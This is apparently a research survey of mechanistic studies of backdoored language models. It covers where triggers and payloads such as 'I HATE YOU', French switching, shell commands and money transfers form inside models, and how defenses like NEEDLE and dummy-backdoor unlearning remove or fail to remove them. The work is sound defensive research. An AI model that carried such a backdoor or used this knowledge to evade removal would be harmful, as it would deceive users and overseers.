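| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

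The fixed refusal is the most similar of these payloads to "I HATE YOU", and it resisted ablation best. In Llama-2-7B, patching one head in layer 30 into clean runs raised the refusal's per-token probability by about 20%, yet ablating the four highest-ranked heads left ASR at 100%. A head can therefore promote a payload without being needed for it. The refusal figures also depend on an exact match with the fixed sentence, which a later re-evaluation criticized as a measure.

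Yu and colleagues then summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector". Adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a clean prompt, at the most favorable layer, raised ASR from zero to between 26.6% and 100%. Vectors built from random heads reached at most 6.7%. Subtracting the backdoor vector on triggered prompts brought ASR below 5% for four of the six backdoors, including Llama's fixed refusal, where ASR was still 69.5% after the same 32 heads were ablated. Subtraction may have worked better there because it also cancels a similar signal written by other heads, which ablating the 32 heads doesn't remove.

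The vector worked best when added in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27. The researchers infer that it represents an early-to-middle stage of the backdoor. However, the vector is a sum of head outputs that can come from any layer, and adding it at layer 5 supplies some of those outputs long before the model would normally compute them. The result shows that later layers can turn the vector into the payload, but the layer where adding it works best may not be where the signal normally arises.

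*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found individual heads to be far more important in another ablation study. Making one head at a time attend equally to all earlier tokens cut ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger, in the layers most critical to the backdoor. However, the altered head still writes an average of everything before it into the residual stream, and that unusual output might disrupt later layers more than no output would.

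### The same payload with two triggers

In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer used cross-model patching to study almost the same backdoor as in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a clean one with no backdoor and two that learned to print "I HATE YOU!" in response to either the five-token DEPLOYMENT marker or a single emoji. They then copied attention head outputs from the clean model into the backdoored ones and measured how much closer the output probabilities came to the clean model's.

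The attention patterns differed most in layers 20 to 30. For the emoji, the most influential heads were in layers 20 to 25, and replacing about 24 heads lowered the similarity of the outputs below the researchers' threshold. The longer marker required replacing about 31 heads, which were more scattered. This fits the idea that a trigger of several tokens takes more attention heads to assemble, but the comparison uses only one model for each trigger and one example prompt about the weather in London.

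Lasnier and colleagues object that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one doesn't separate the trigger's circuit from other changes that poisoning caused. Cross-model patching of defended models has the same problem, because the defense may have changed many things unrelated to the backdoor.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the payload

Two studies from 2026 used sparse autoencoders to divide activations into parts. These networks learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a language.

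In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or on requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests helped exclude features that merely indicate that French is coming. They then removed the selected features on triggered prompts and, separately, added them to clean ones.

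At layer 15 of the larger model, features in the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream all identified the trigger almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control. Removing a set of them reduced the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. One attention feature with a perfect detection score had no effect when removed and produced French on only 1% of clean prompts when added. These are the best results from a search over many autoencoders, so they show what is possible at each site rather than what a typical attempt would achieve.

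Features after the last MLP also failed to control the output language. They mostly promoted common French words, and removing them did not reduce the rate of French, which went from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as signs that the output language has already been determined. A defended model might therefore detect the trigger reliably without having a working backdoor.

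Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, classified features by comparing a never-backdoored model and a backdoored one, each with and without the trigger. They measured the logit of the attacker's label minus that of the correct label. On a news-classification task with a phrase trigger, the trigger alone raised this difference by 0.5 in the never-backdoored model, and poisoning alone raised it by almost nothing on clean inputs. Together they raised it by 18.7, of which the researchers attribute 18.2 to the interaction between trigger and poisoning. Any working backdoor should show a large interaction, so finding which features produced it was more informative.

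Researchers sorted the 60 most influential features in each backdoored model into four types. Interaction features activate almost only when the backdoored model receives the trigger. Suppressed features are normally active but become inactive when the backdoor runs. Mixed features contribute to ordinary processing and may activate more strongly with the trigger. Weight-modified features are more active in the backdoored model whether or not the trigger is present.

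The mix of feature types depended on how the attacker had poisoned the data. Dirty-label poisoning adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels, while clean-label poisoning adds it only to examples that already have the desired label. In Gemma-2-9B, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were interaction features and 9 to 13 were mixed after dirty-label poisoning, compared with 10 to 16 and 23 to 26 after clean-label poisoning. Holding these features at reference values reduced ASR to at most 10.8% in most dirty-label settings and 15.4% in most clean-label ones, so they influence the payload.

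### Why the maps disagree

The maps differ partly because the researchers tested different components and gave the backdoor different places to form.

| Study | Payload and training | Components tested | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | Toxic text; fine-tuning | Whole attention modules and MLPs | MLPs in layers 2–6 of 24 |
| Lasnier and colleagues | French or German; pretraining | Residual stream and single heads | Trigger forms early; shared French heads in the 8B model are late |
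| *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* | French; pretraining | Residual stream, attention, MLPs and early heads | Heads in layers 3–7, then the last MLP |
| Yu and colleagues | Wrong label, refusal or compliance; fine-tuning | Single heads | A few heads; their summed output works best in early and middle layers |
| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | "I HATE YOU!"; fine-tuning of attention only | Single heads | Layers 20–30 |
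| Antoun and colleagues | French or German; pretraining | Autoencoder features | Residual stream, especially in middle layers |

Studies seem to disagree about whether backdoors form in the MLPs or in attention largely because their methods differ. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer changed only the attention weights, so their backdoors could not have formed in the MLPs. Yu and colleagues changed both but ranked only attention heads. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that even in the toy models, where the MLPs were decisive, attention was necessary but could stay as it was before poisoning. Its ordinary operation was apparently enough to carry information between the trigger and other words.

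Differences in method also help explain why two studies of the same Gaperon model and French trigger emphasize different parts of the pathway. The study that traced the French signal tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so it could not have identified the heads in layers 27 and 30 that Lasnier and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible if early heads assemble the signal and a few late heads help the last MLP produce French.

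The payload probably matters too, though the evidence is less clear. In Llama-2-7B, ablating 32 heads nearly eliminated harmful compliance but left most of the fixed refusals intact. A chat model already has many ways to refuse, which may make that payload harder to disable. But the triggers also differed, and the same three backdoors gave different results in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues also found their backdoor vectors slightly less effective in that model, and they suggest this may be because groups of its heads share some parameters.

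None of these studies planted the same backdoor in the same model at two different stages of training. The two Gaperon backdoors came from pretraining and the others from fine-tuning, but they also differ in trigger, payload and model, so it is unclear whether pretraining itself produces the long, hidden middle stage of the French backdoor. For a defended model, the safest map of the backdoor pathway comes from its own backdoored version, with the same trigger and prompts.

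### New signals and borrowed outputs

The evidence that the backdoor reuses ordinary language components is strongest at the stage where the model produces the new language. Shared attention heads help produce the output language, and the last MLP processes the trigger signal together with signals from ordinary French. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without triggers. Adding single features from these autoencoders produced French on 91% of clean prompts and German on 93%, so an ordinary language feature can cause the switch by itself.

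In their layer-by-layer experiments, features selected for responding to the German trigger produced German on at most 1% of clean prompts. They attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data, but the model could evidently write German when given an ordinary German feature. The trigger's signal may instead be spread over several directions, so that adding one is not enough.

Detection and transmission look more like additions made by the poisoning. The early Gaperon heads that assemble the French trigger had almost no effect when the researchers shuffled its tokens, and classifiers for ordinary French could not detect the signal in the middle layers. But these stages are still partly general. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features responded to both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers the researchers could compare, while the smaller model had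 no such overlap.

A few findings suggest that a backdoor can also have its own payload stage. Lamparth and Reuel adjusted their replacement for the first MLP in a three-layer toy model so that the trigger still led to negative words but ordinary negative words almost never did. At least in that model, the trigger's route to a negative output was separable from the usual one. The interaction features that dominate dirty-label backdoors also suggest this, because they promote the attacker's label and are nearly inactive otherwise. But for Gemma, Zeng and colleagues used an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Gemma 2 models, so its dictionary was not built around their backdoors. A feature that is inactive on news articles without the trigger might still have an ordinary use on other text.

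None of these studies compared the attention heads that produce "I HATE YOU" after the marker with those that produce it in ordinary dialogue. Any chat model can write those three words, but backdoor training had to teach the model to answer every question with them. If that training only added a new signal to start an existing routine in the last layers, a patch might start the same routine in a model that never had the backdoor, so the test needs such a model as a control.

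## What has been found inside language models after a backdoor defense?

Four studies from 2026 give evidence on what backdoor defenses do, or would have to do, inside a language model. None used the patching test in either direction. Some of their experiments delete or retrain part of the weights and then measure the model's behavior, while others only observe activations. Either kind can suggest that a dormant pathway exists, but neither directly shows that the defended model's current weights can still turn a trigger signal into the payload.

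### How quickly a backdoor returns

The reactivation test is an intervention on the weights. Fu and Gao applied it mainly to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers. They planted a backdoor in a LoRA adapter by training on 1,000 ordinary technical questions and 50 poisoned ones, with a shell command as the payload. An adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices:

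W′ = W + βBA

A compresses the input to eight numbers, B expands those numbers into an output, and β is a fixed scale.

Their basic defense deletes one direction from each B. They ran 12 questions with and without a suffix, recorded how the suffix changed the adapter's output, and found the direction u along which the output varied most. Replacing B with (I − uuᵀ)B removes the u component from the adapter's output, and this brought ASR to zero. The table shows how the defended model and four others responded to retraining on five poisoned examples.

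| Model before retraining | ASR after one pass | ASR after two passes | Loss in the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter, one direction deleted from each B | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Backdoored adapter, six directions deleted from both A and B | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Backdoored adapter, six directions deleted and benign ones added | 0% | 25.0% | 2.646 |
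| Never-backdoored adapter | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

Loss is lower when the model assigns the poisoned answers a higher probability. If the reported loss is the usual average per token, the first defended model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 67%, compared with about 10% for the clean base model. The never-backdoored adapter had also been trained on 1,000 ordinary examples, but it made the payload harder to learn, so ordinary adapter training does not explain why the payload returned so quickly.

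Most of these figures come from a single run on 12 prompts, so each prompt counts for 8.3 percentage points. Fu and Gao repeated part of the test with 50 prompts and three random seeds. The one-direction defense, this time on an adapter with three triggers, again reached 100% after one pass, and the clean base model stayed at 0%. The adapter with added benign directions did worse than before, reaching 43.3% after two passes, about the same as the never-backdoored adapter at 42.0%.

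The difference between the defended and base models also depends on the payload. When the payload was a phishing message in Chinese, the defended model reached 100% after one pass, while the base model reached 25%.

Before these experiments, researchers judged defenses by retraining the defended model. Fu and Gao trace the method to work on safety training and unlearning, including 2024 papers by Lynch and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues. That work found that fine-tuning on a few examples could recover behavior suppressed by earlier training. In such cases the safety was superficial, because it held for ordinary prompts but not after a small change to the weights.

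### What the speed of relearning depends on

Fu and Gao call their explanation a three-tier mechanism decomposition. The tiers describe how fast a model relearns the backdoor and do not correspond to the detection, transmission and production stages inside the model.

They argue that the result after one pass depends on how strongly a suffix still changes the defended adapter's output. To vary this, they deleted one more direction from both A and B in each of six rounds. The remaining trigger difference fell from 58.3% of its original size after round one to 12.4% after round six. One-pass ASR was 100% after each of the first two rounds, then 75%, 41.7%, 8.3% and finally zero. Their best evidence that part of the backdoor survives is that their single-direction edit of B had also left 58.3% of the difference in place, although its ASR before retraining was zero.

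Each round also made the adapter smaller, so Fu and Gao tested whether size alone mattered. They shuffled or rotated the poisoned B matrices, which kept the adapter larger than the defended one but scrambled what it had learned. It then relearned no faster than the clean base model. They also added random noise to the poisoned adapter until it was as large as the never-backdoored one, and ASR was 100% after one pass. But that adapter still contained its whole backdoor, so the noise experiment is weak evidence about defended models.

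After two passes, the result depends on how easily the base model learns the backdoor from scratch. Even the adapter put through six rounds of deletion reached 100%. Deleting more of an adapter can at best make the model as resistant as the base model.

Models resisted relearning more than that only when they contained benign training. Fu and Gao attribute the extra resistance to directions in the benign adapter that oppose the poisoned update. They tested this by randomly rotating the never-backdoored adapter, which changed its directions but preserved its size and singular values (the strengths of those directions). ASR after two passes rose from 41.7% to 100%, and first-pass loss fell to 2.309, close to the base model's. A defense can slow relearning by adding something to the model, so slow relearning does not prove that the old backdoor is gone.

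The trigger difference is not very specific to the trigger. Fu and Gao obtained nearly the same direction from polite suffixes such as "thank you" as from suffixes that included the real trigger. Both aligned closely with the strongest output direction of B, with median cosines of 0.92 and 0.88. Deleting the direction therefore removes whatever the adapter writes most strongly. When they applied the deletion to a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. The edited model may retain effects of ordinary training as well as parts of the backdoor.

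The test also does not show which stage of the backdoor survived. Low loss on the poisoned examples could mean that the model still connects the trigger to the payload, or that it still gives the exact command a high probability and only has to relearn when to print it. Retraining with the old payload and a new trigger would help distinguish these explanations, but Fu and Gao do not report this control.

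Relearning also depends on whether the tester merges the defended adapter or continues training it. In the main test, Fu and Gao merged the defended adapter into the base model and attached a new one. If they set B to zero and kept the poisoned A, the product BA was zero, so merging discarded A and the model relearned exactly like the base model. If they instead continued training the defended adapter, A could still respond to the trigger. On average, 3.47% of the energy in the first gradient for B then pointed along the deleted direction, compared with 0.11% for a random direction. This shows that retraining tends to restore the deleted direction. A never-backdoored adapter would be a stronger comparison than a random direction, because any adapter that starts to learn the payload may favor its strongest outputs.

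### Deleting the backdoor's direction from the whole model

The NEEDLE defense edits a model's full weights without retraining it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) introduced it in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* and assume that the defender already knows the trigger. At each layer, they averaged residual-stream activations over the model's answers to 100 prompts with the trigger and, separately, 100 without it. They took the difference between the two averages and removed its component along the average without the trigger, which gave a backdoor direction b for each layer. They then edited the matrices through which attention and the MLPs write to the residual stream in layers 12 to 34, so that they no longer write along b.

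This direction, b, overlapped with those the models use to refuse harmful requests. For a backdoor with the payload "You are stupid!" in Gemma-3-4B, deleting b alone raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions at each layer while deleting b.

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models, with payloads that were insults, fixed refusals or a false password-like key in program code. The edit cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. Both models stopped producing the key entirely. The fixed refusal was hardest to remove because its direction lies largely in the subspace that NEEDLE protects. Its ASR remained as high as 15.5% in Qwen.

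The evidence from inside the defended model is observational. Kim and colleagues plotted late-layer activations in Gemma along two coordinates, the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace. Before the edit, the trigger for the insult moved activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After the edit, activations from prompts with and without the trigger coincided along that direction, but triggered prompts still had a somewhat larger component in the refusal subspace. For the fixed refusal, prompts with and without the trigger became indistinguishable in the plot.

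That plot is weak evidence of removal. NEEDLE's edit prevents layers 12 to 34 from writing along the plotted direction, so the edit itself produces some of the agreement there. A trigger signal could survive along other directions that the plot does not show. The averages also include the answer's tokens, and for the insult the two answers differ before the edit. Once the defended model writes an ordinary answer, its activations over that answer should look more ordinary, regardless of how the defense blocked the payload.

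Further tests suggest that the deleted direction contains a good deal of payload. Kim and colleagues decoded it with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the output tokens that an activation promotes from its average effect on the final layer. The direction for the insult decoded to words such as "stupid" and "idiots", and the one for the false key to "KEY" and "PRIVATE". Fragments of the trigger "BadMagic" also appeared. The effect of deleting a direction also depended on where it was measured. In Gemma, deleting a direction measured at the last token of the prompt left ASR at 100%, while deleting one measured over the whole answer cut it to 5.5%. In Qwen, the figures were 9.0% and 2.5%, so deleting a direction measured from the prompt alone was almost enough to disable the backdoor.

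Kim and colleagues ran causal experiments on activations only to check the refusal directions, and only on the backdoored models before the edit. They added or removed those directions at a middle layer and compared the effect with that of random changes of equal size. The experiments support the choice of directions to protect, but they do not test whether the edited model still has a dormant pathway.

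### The challenge to NEEDLE

Fu and Gao claim that NEEDLE leaves much of the backdoor in place when the backdoor is in a LoRA adapter. In their test, ASR was still 27.5% across 20 suffixes and 58.3% on the 12 prompts used for reactivation. It reached 100% after one pass of retraining. They attribute the remaining backdoor to the small number of dimensions in an adapter. On average, 54.7% of the strength of the main trigger direction overlapped with the main direction for clean inputs, and an edit that protects the clean direction must leave that overlap in place.

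However, they tested an adaptation of NEEDLE whose formula differs from the published one. Kim and colleagues use

W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where u is the part of b outside the protected directions. The division by ‖u‖² makes the change large enough to cancel the whole component along b. Fu and Gao instead delete only what lies along u.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the backdoor direction be b = (0.6, 0.8), and let the first coordinate be protected, so u = (0, 0.8). Suppose a matrix writes the output (0.6, 0.8), which lies entirely along b. The published edit subtracts (0, 1.25) and gives (0.6, −0.45). The protected coordinate is unchanged, and the component along b is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.45 = 0. Fu and Gao's version sets the second coordinate to zero and gives (0.6, 0), whose component along b is 0.36, so 36% of the backdoor signal remains.

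The remainder that Fu and Gao calculate therefore describes their version of NEEDLE, not necessarily the published one. Their version also protects a different direction, taken from clean inputs rather than from refusals, and edits only the adapter. Their reactivation result does not show whether published NEEDLE suppresses or removes a backdoor, because their version still produced the payload on more than half the prompts before retraining. Kim and colleagues leave relearning after the edit to future work.

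A backdoor planted in an adapter might be unusually easy to capture with a single direction, because an adapter has few dimensions. To address this, Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor through full fine-tuning. One direction per layer still reduced ASR from 100% to 5.0% in Gemma and 2.0% in Qwen.

Fu and Gao's own one-direction edit did not always work, though. In Spark-X2.6-4B, average ASR only fell from 17.5% to 16.2%, and the original trigger still worked every time. They had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its strength to stop it. They had calibrated the edit on polite suffixes alone, and it left ASR at 54.2% in Qwen2.5-0.5B when the trigger was a sentence with a double negative. A defense that deletes one direction may therefore miss parts of a backdoor that use other directions.

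### Which weights hold the link between trigger and payload

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, undid some of the weight changes that poisoning had made to Llama-2-7B-Chat to find which weights a defense would need to change. No defense had been applied to the model, so the experiment cannot show what a defense leaves behind.

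The backdoor survived when Li and Kim undid all the changes to attention, but not when they undid all the changes to the MLPs. They then undid the MLP changes in consecutive layers only, and needed at least 12 layers to remove the backdoor, wherever in the model those layers were. When they also undid the attention changes in the same layers, four to six layers were enough. The backdoor survived even when they moved the MLP changes to different layers.

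They conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and payload many times over, and that attention mainly amplifies the trigger signal. This resembles Lamparth and Reuel's finding in GPT-2, except that in Llama the link was not confined to early layers. This conclusion cannot hold for every backdoor, because Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer planted theirs by training attention alone. Li and Kim's summary of these tests reports only whether the backdoor persisted, not the ASR, so partial effects are hard to judge.

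If the link is that redundant, a defense has to weaken many MLPs at once before ASR falls.

Fu and Gao found a different pattern across layers when they deleted trigger directions from one part of the adapter at a time. They scaled the edits so that each changed B by the same total amount. The attack success rate (ASR) before any edit was 60.4%.

| Part of the adapter edited | ASR after the edit |
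|---|---|
| Late layers (16–23) | 12.5% |
| All layers | 19.6% |
| MLPs only | 30.4% |
| Attention only | 46.2% |
| Middle layers (8–15) | 66.7% |
| Early layers (0–7) | 70.8% |

They infer that the last third of the model is mainly responsible for producing the payload. Edits to the early or middle layers made the backdoor more active, and false activations on clean prompts rose from 8.3% to as much as 66.7%. This suggests that those edits disrupted whatever kept the payload switched off in ordinary use but left the model able to produce it.

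Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the best place to edit may not be the backdoor's only location. By default they edited layers 12 to 34 of Gemma, which left one insult backdoor with an ASR of 3.0%. Editing layers 1 to 22 instead lowered the ASR to zero but reduced the model's general ability more. Blocking a signal early can work as well as blocking it late if every route passes through the edited layers. The type of edit also differed between studies. Li and Kim undid whole weight changes, while the other two groups deleted selected directions.

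Li and Kim used their finding to build a defense called BD-VAX, which needs neither the trigger nor a clean model. The defender makes several copies of the suspicious model, inserts a new backdoor into each, and trains matching copies on clean data alone. The defender then subtracts the weights of each clean-trained copy from those of its backdoored partner to find what the new backdoor changed. Components that change in many pairs are likely to be useful for backdoors in general, so the defender removes or resets them and then repairs the model with light fine-tuning.

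Li and Kim report consistent backdoor removal across their attacks, but results varied widely when Kim and colleagues adapted BD-VAX for comparison with NEEDLE. ASR for the insult fell to between 0% and 15.0%, while two fixed-refusal backdoors in Gemma remained at 71.5% and 96.5%. The weights that different backdoors share may therefore include only some of the weights that a particular backdoor uses.

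### Recognizing the trigger without carrying out the payload

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured whether a model recognized the trigger separately from whether it carried out the payload. They trained Qwen3-8B as an agent, a model that uses software tools for tasks such as managing files or bank accounts. The triggers included city names, a range of internet addresses and a formal writing style, and the payloads included deleting a file and transferring money. They trained the backdoored models to respond to a trigger by writing a fixed recognition phrase as well as carrying out the payload. The recognition rate was the share of triggered inputs that produced the phrase, which could be compared with ASR.

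A model can recognize a backdoor trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues retrained three models to acknowledge a known trigger, decline the payload and continue with the user's task, then measured the result from the models' output. The models stopped carrying out the payload but still wrote the recognition phrase every time. Because the retraining taught them to keep the phrase, the result does not show that recognition survives defenses in general.

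With their other training method, Huang and colleagues taught the model to complete the user's task without mentioning the trigger. A model could learn to omit the phrase and still detect the trigger internally, so a missing phrase doesn't prove that the model has stopped recognizing the trigger, either.

They looked for such hidden detection with the Jacobian lens, which is again an observational method. In one backdoored model, a particular range of internet addresses triggered a money transfer, and tokens related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. They then added a second backdoor to this model and trained that one away. The original trigger no longer caused the transfer, but trigger-related tokens still appeared in the lens's top ten in some layers.

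Huang and colleagues interpret these tokens as traces of awareness of the trigger, but another of their examples makes that uncertain. When they gave the original backdoored model a harmless address, it did not transfer money, yet trigger-related tokens remained prominent until the last layer. Such tokens may therefore appear for any internet address. A fair test would compare triggered and harmless addresses in both the defended model and one that was never backdoored. Huang and colleagues also calibrated the lens on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and defense training data, which might have made trigger-related tokens more likely to appear.

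Patching these traces into the backdoored model could show whether they still carry a usable trigger signal or are harmless remains of training.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by unlearning a known one

The second backdoor in that experiment was part of a defense. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Huang and colleagues credit this approach to Lin and colleagues (2025) and Kim and Lee (2026). It would make most sense if different backdoors relied on some of the same mechanisms inside the model.

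Huang and colleagues report that planting the dummy backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. Of the rest, 15 persisted, 10 survived in part and 19 were rerouted, meaning that the attacker's trigger now set off the dummy backdoor's payload. (These 44 cases match the percentage only if the total was about 100 experiments, not 115.) Training the dummy backdoor away then eliminated almost all the survivors. The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs in which the model learned to do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 in which it learned to acknowledge the trigger and decline.

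Rerouting, in which the attacker's trigger produces the defender's payload, is the clearest sign of shared machinery, because the model must still detect the attacker's trigger and pass on a signal. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two city names, the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted. But those pairs also shared a recognition phrase, because Huang and colleagues assigned one phrase to each type of trigger. The second round of training may have only taught the model to follow that phrase with a new action, so the shared part could be the written phrase rather than a common detection circuit.

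Rerouting also complicates patching, because an experimenter who measured only the original payload would find an ASR of zero and might see no recovery from a patch, even though the defended model still detected the original trigger. Both payloads would need to be scored.

Models with several backdoors gave mixed evidence. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors at once, adding a dummy backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%), so the backdoors seemed to make one another harder to erase. But directly training away one of the planted backdoors brought the attack success rate below 5% for 52 of 60 others. Training away a backdoor triggered by a range of internet addresses had the least effect on the others.

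Backdoors can disappear together without sharing weights, since further fine-tuning may damage several separate pathways. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples with no trigger reduced ASR for the insult to between 0% and 22.5%, but left ASR for the false key and the fixed refusal at 92% or more. The side effects of a dummy backdoor should therefore be compared with those of equally long training on ordinary data before they count as evidence of shared weights. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* also examines whether unlearning one backdoor affects others.

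### Why reactivation and patching can disagree

A defended model can pass a reactivation test and fail a patching test, or the reverse. A reactivation test measures how little training is needed to restore the backdoor. Patching tests whether the model, with its current weights, can carry out the payload when the right activations are inserted.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that detection, transmission and production each have a strength between 0 and 1, and that the model prints the payload when the product of the three exceeds 0.5. If a defense weakens each stage to 0.6, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22 and ASR is zero. Patching in the backdoored model's activations just after detection raises detection to 1, but the product is still only 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the payload does not return. Retraining only has to raise each stage to 0.8, which gives 0.8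 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, so the backdoor could return quickly even though the patch failed.

Another defense might destroy detection and leave the other two stages intact. The same patch would then restore the payload completely, but retraining would have to build a new detector from scratch. If detection is the hardest stage to learn, the defended model might need as much training as a clean one, and the reactivation test would show no difference between them. If production is harder because the payload is a long, exact command, the defended model would need much less training than a clean one.

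Fu and Gao's one-direction defense may have weakened every stage of the backdoor, or it may have removed the model's detection of the trigger and left its production of the backdoor's output intact. Patches at different layers could help tell these cases apart. If every stage was weakened, patches would succeed only once they restored enough of the lost strength. If only detection was lost, they would succeed at any layer after detection.

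Defenses that add benign directions could produce the opposite disagreement. In Fu and Gao's experiments, these directions made relearning slower than in the clean base model. Any remaining part of the old backdoor could still respond to a patch, because patching leaves the weights unchanged and so isn't affected by resistance to training.

A backdoor's fast return also doesn't establish what produces the payload afterwards. Fu and Gao trained a new adapter on top of the defended model, so the new weights may have restored the old pathway or built a different one that reused parts of it. Patching between the original backdoored model and the retrained one could test this. Activations from the same heads and MLPs should be interchangeable if both models use the same pathway, whereas the payload would depend on different components in each model if retraining built a new one.

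## Does the defense act while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer?

A defense could stop the payload while the model reads the prompt, by preventing a trigger signal from forming, or while it writes the answer, by keeping the signal from affecting the output. Patching one layer at a time separates early layers from late ones, but every layer takes part in both reading and writing. An experimenter can separate reading from writing by swapping the two models' KV caches.

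### The KV cache

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes two phases of a language model's work, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt, and each attention layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, every attention head computes another vector, the query, and compares it with the stored keys:

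head output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at position i, d is the length of the key vector, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. A position's key determines how much attention it gets, and its value determines what the head copies from it. The KV cache holds these keys and values so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 128K tokens, the cache can take about 40 GiB of memory.

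In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through the cache. Once the "I HATE YOU" model starts its answer, the cache is therefore its only source of information about the marker. If an experimenter replaces the cache with another model's, one model has in effect read the prompt and another writes the answer. Patching the residual stream at one layer does not separate reading from writing, because the recipient's later layers still process the prompt.

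### Swapping caches between fine-tuned and base models

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) used this swap to find out where fine-tuned behaviors arise. Loos and Eberle trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on each of three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then swapped caches between each fine-tuned model and its base model, the same chat model without the adapter. Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, with 20 sampled answers per prompt. They did not test any backdoors or defenses.

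Four tasks taught the model conventions: answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite an instruction to give only the answer. Four taught dispositions: three used bad medical, financial or sports advice to make the model broadly misaligned, and one taught it to agree with false claims (sycophancy). The other four taught capabilities: extracting records in JSON (a structured data format), converting sentences into labeled trees (semantic parsing), and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words.

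Loos and Eberle copied three different amounts of the cache:

- **All of the prompt except its last token.** The recipient processes that token itself and then writes the answer.
- **The whole prompt.** The recipient still chooses the first word of the answer, but later words draw on the donor's keys and values for the last prompt token.
- **The prompt and the answer.** The recipient chooses every word, but the donor also processes each word and supplies its keys and values.

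Conventions generally transferred from the fine-tuned model's cache to the base model. In Qwen2.5, the base model answered in German 78–97% of the time, depending on the fine-tuning learning rate. Lowercase transferred less well in that model, at about 48%. Dispositions also transferred substantially, but usually only when the patch included the last prompt token or the answer. With the largest patch, the cache from the medical-advice model made Qwen2.5 give misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model. Capabilities mostly did not transfer, apart from some success with pronunciation.

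When the fine-tuned models wrote from the base model's cache, they lost most conventions and dispositions but kept most capabilities. Loos and Eberle sorted the behaviors by whether the fine-tuned model's cache was enough to produce them in the base model and whether the fine-tuned model relied on that cache.

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on its cache |
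|---|---|---|
| **Cache is enough for the base model** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning in Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Cache is not enough** | Misalignment in Qwen, when the patch omits the last prompt token | JSON extraction, semantic parsing, both pronunciation tasks |

Loos and Eberle suggest that where a behavior transfers, fine-tuning works like an instruction written into the model's cached representation of the prompt. The base model can already write German, so it only needs the cue. The JSON task uses key names and codes that appear only in the training data, and ordinary fine-tuning apparently does not put such details in the cache. But a cache can hold a skill. They cite other work in which an unmodified model matched the reasoning accuracy of a fine-tuned one when given caches trained for that purpose.

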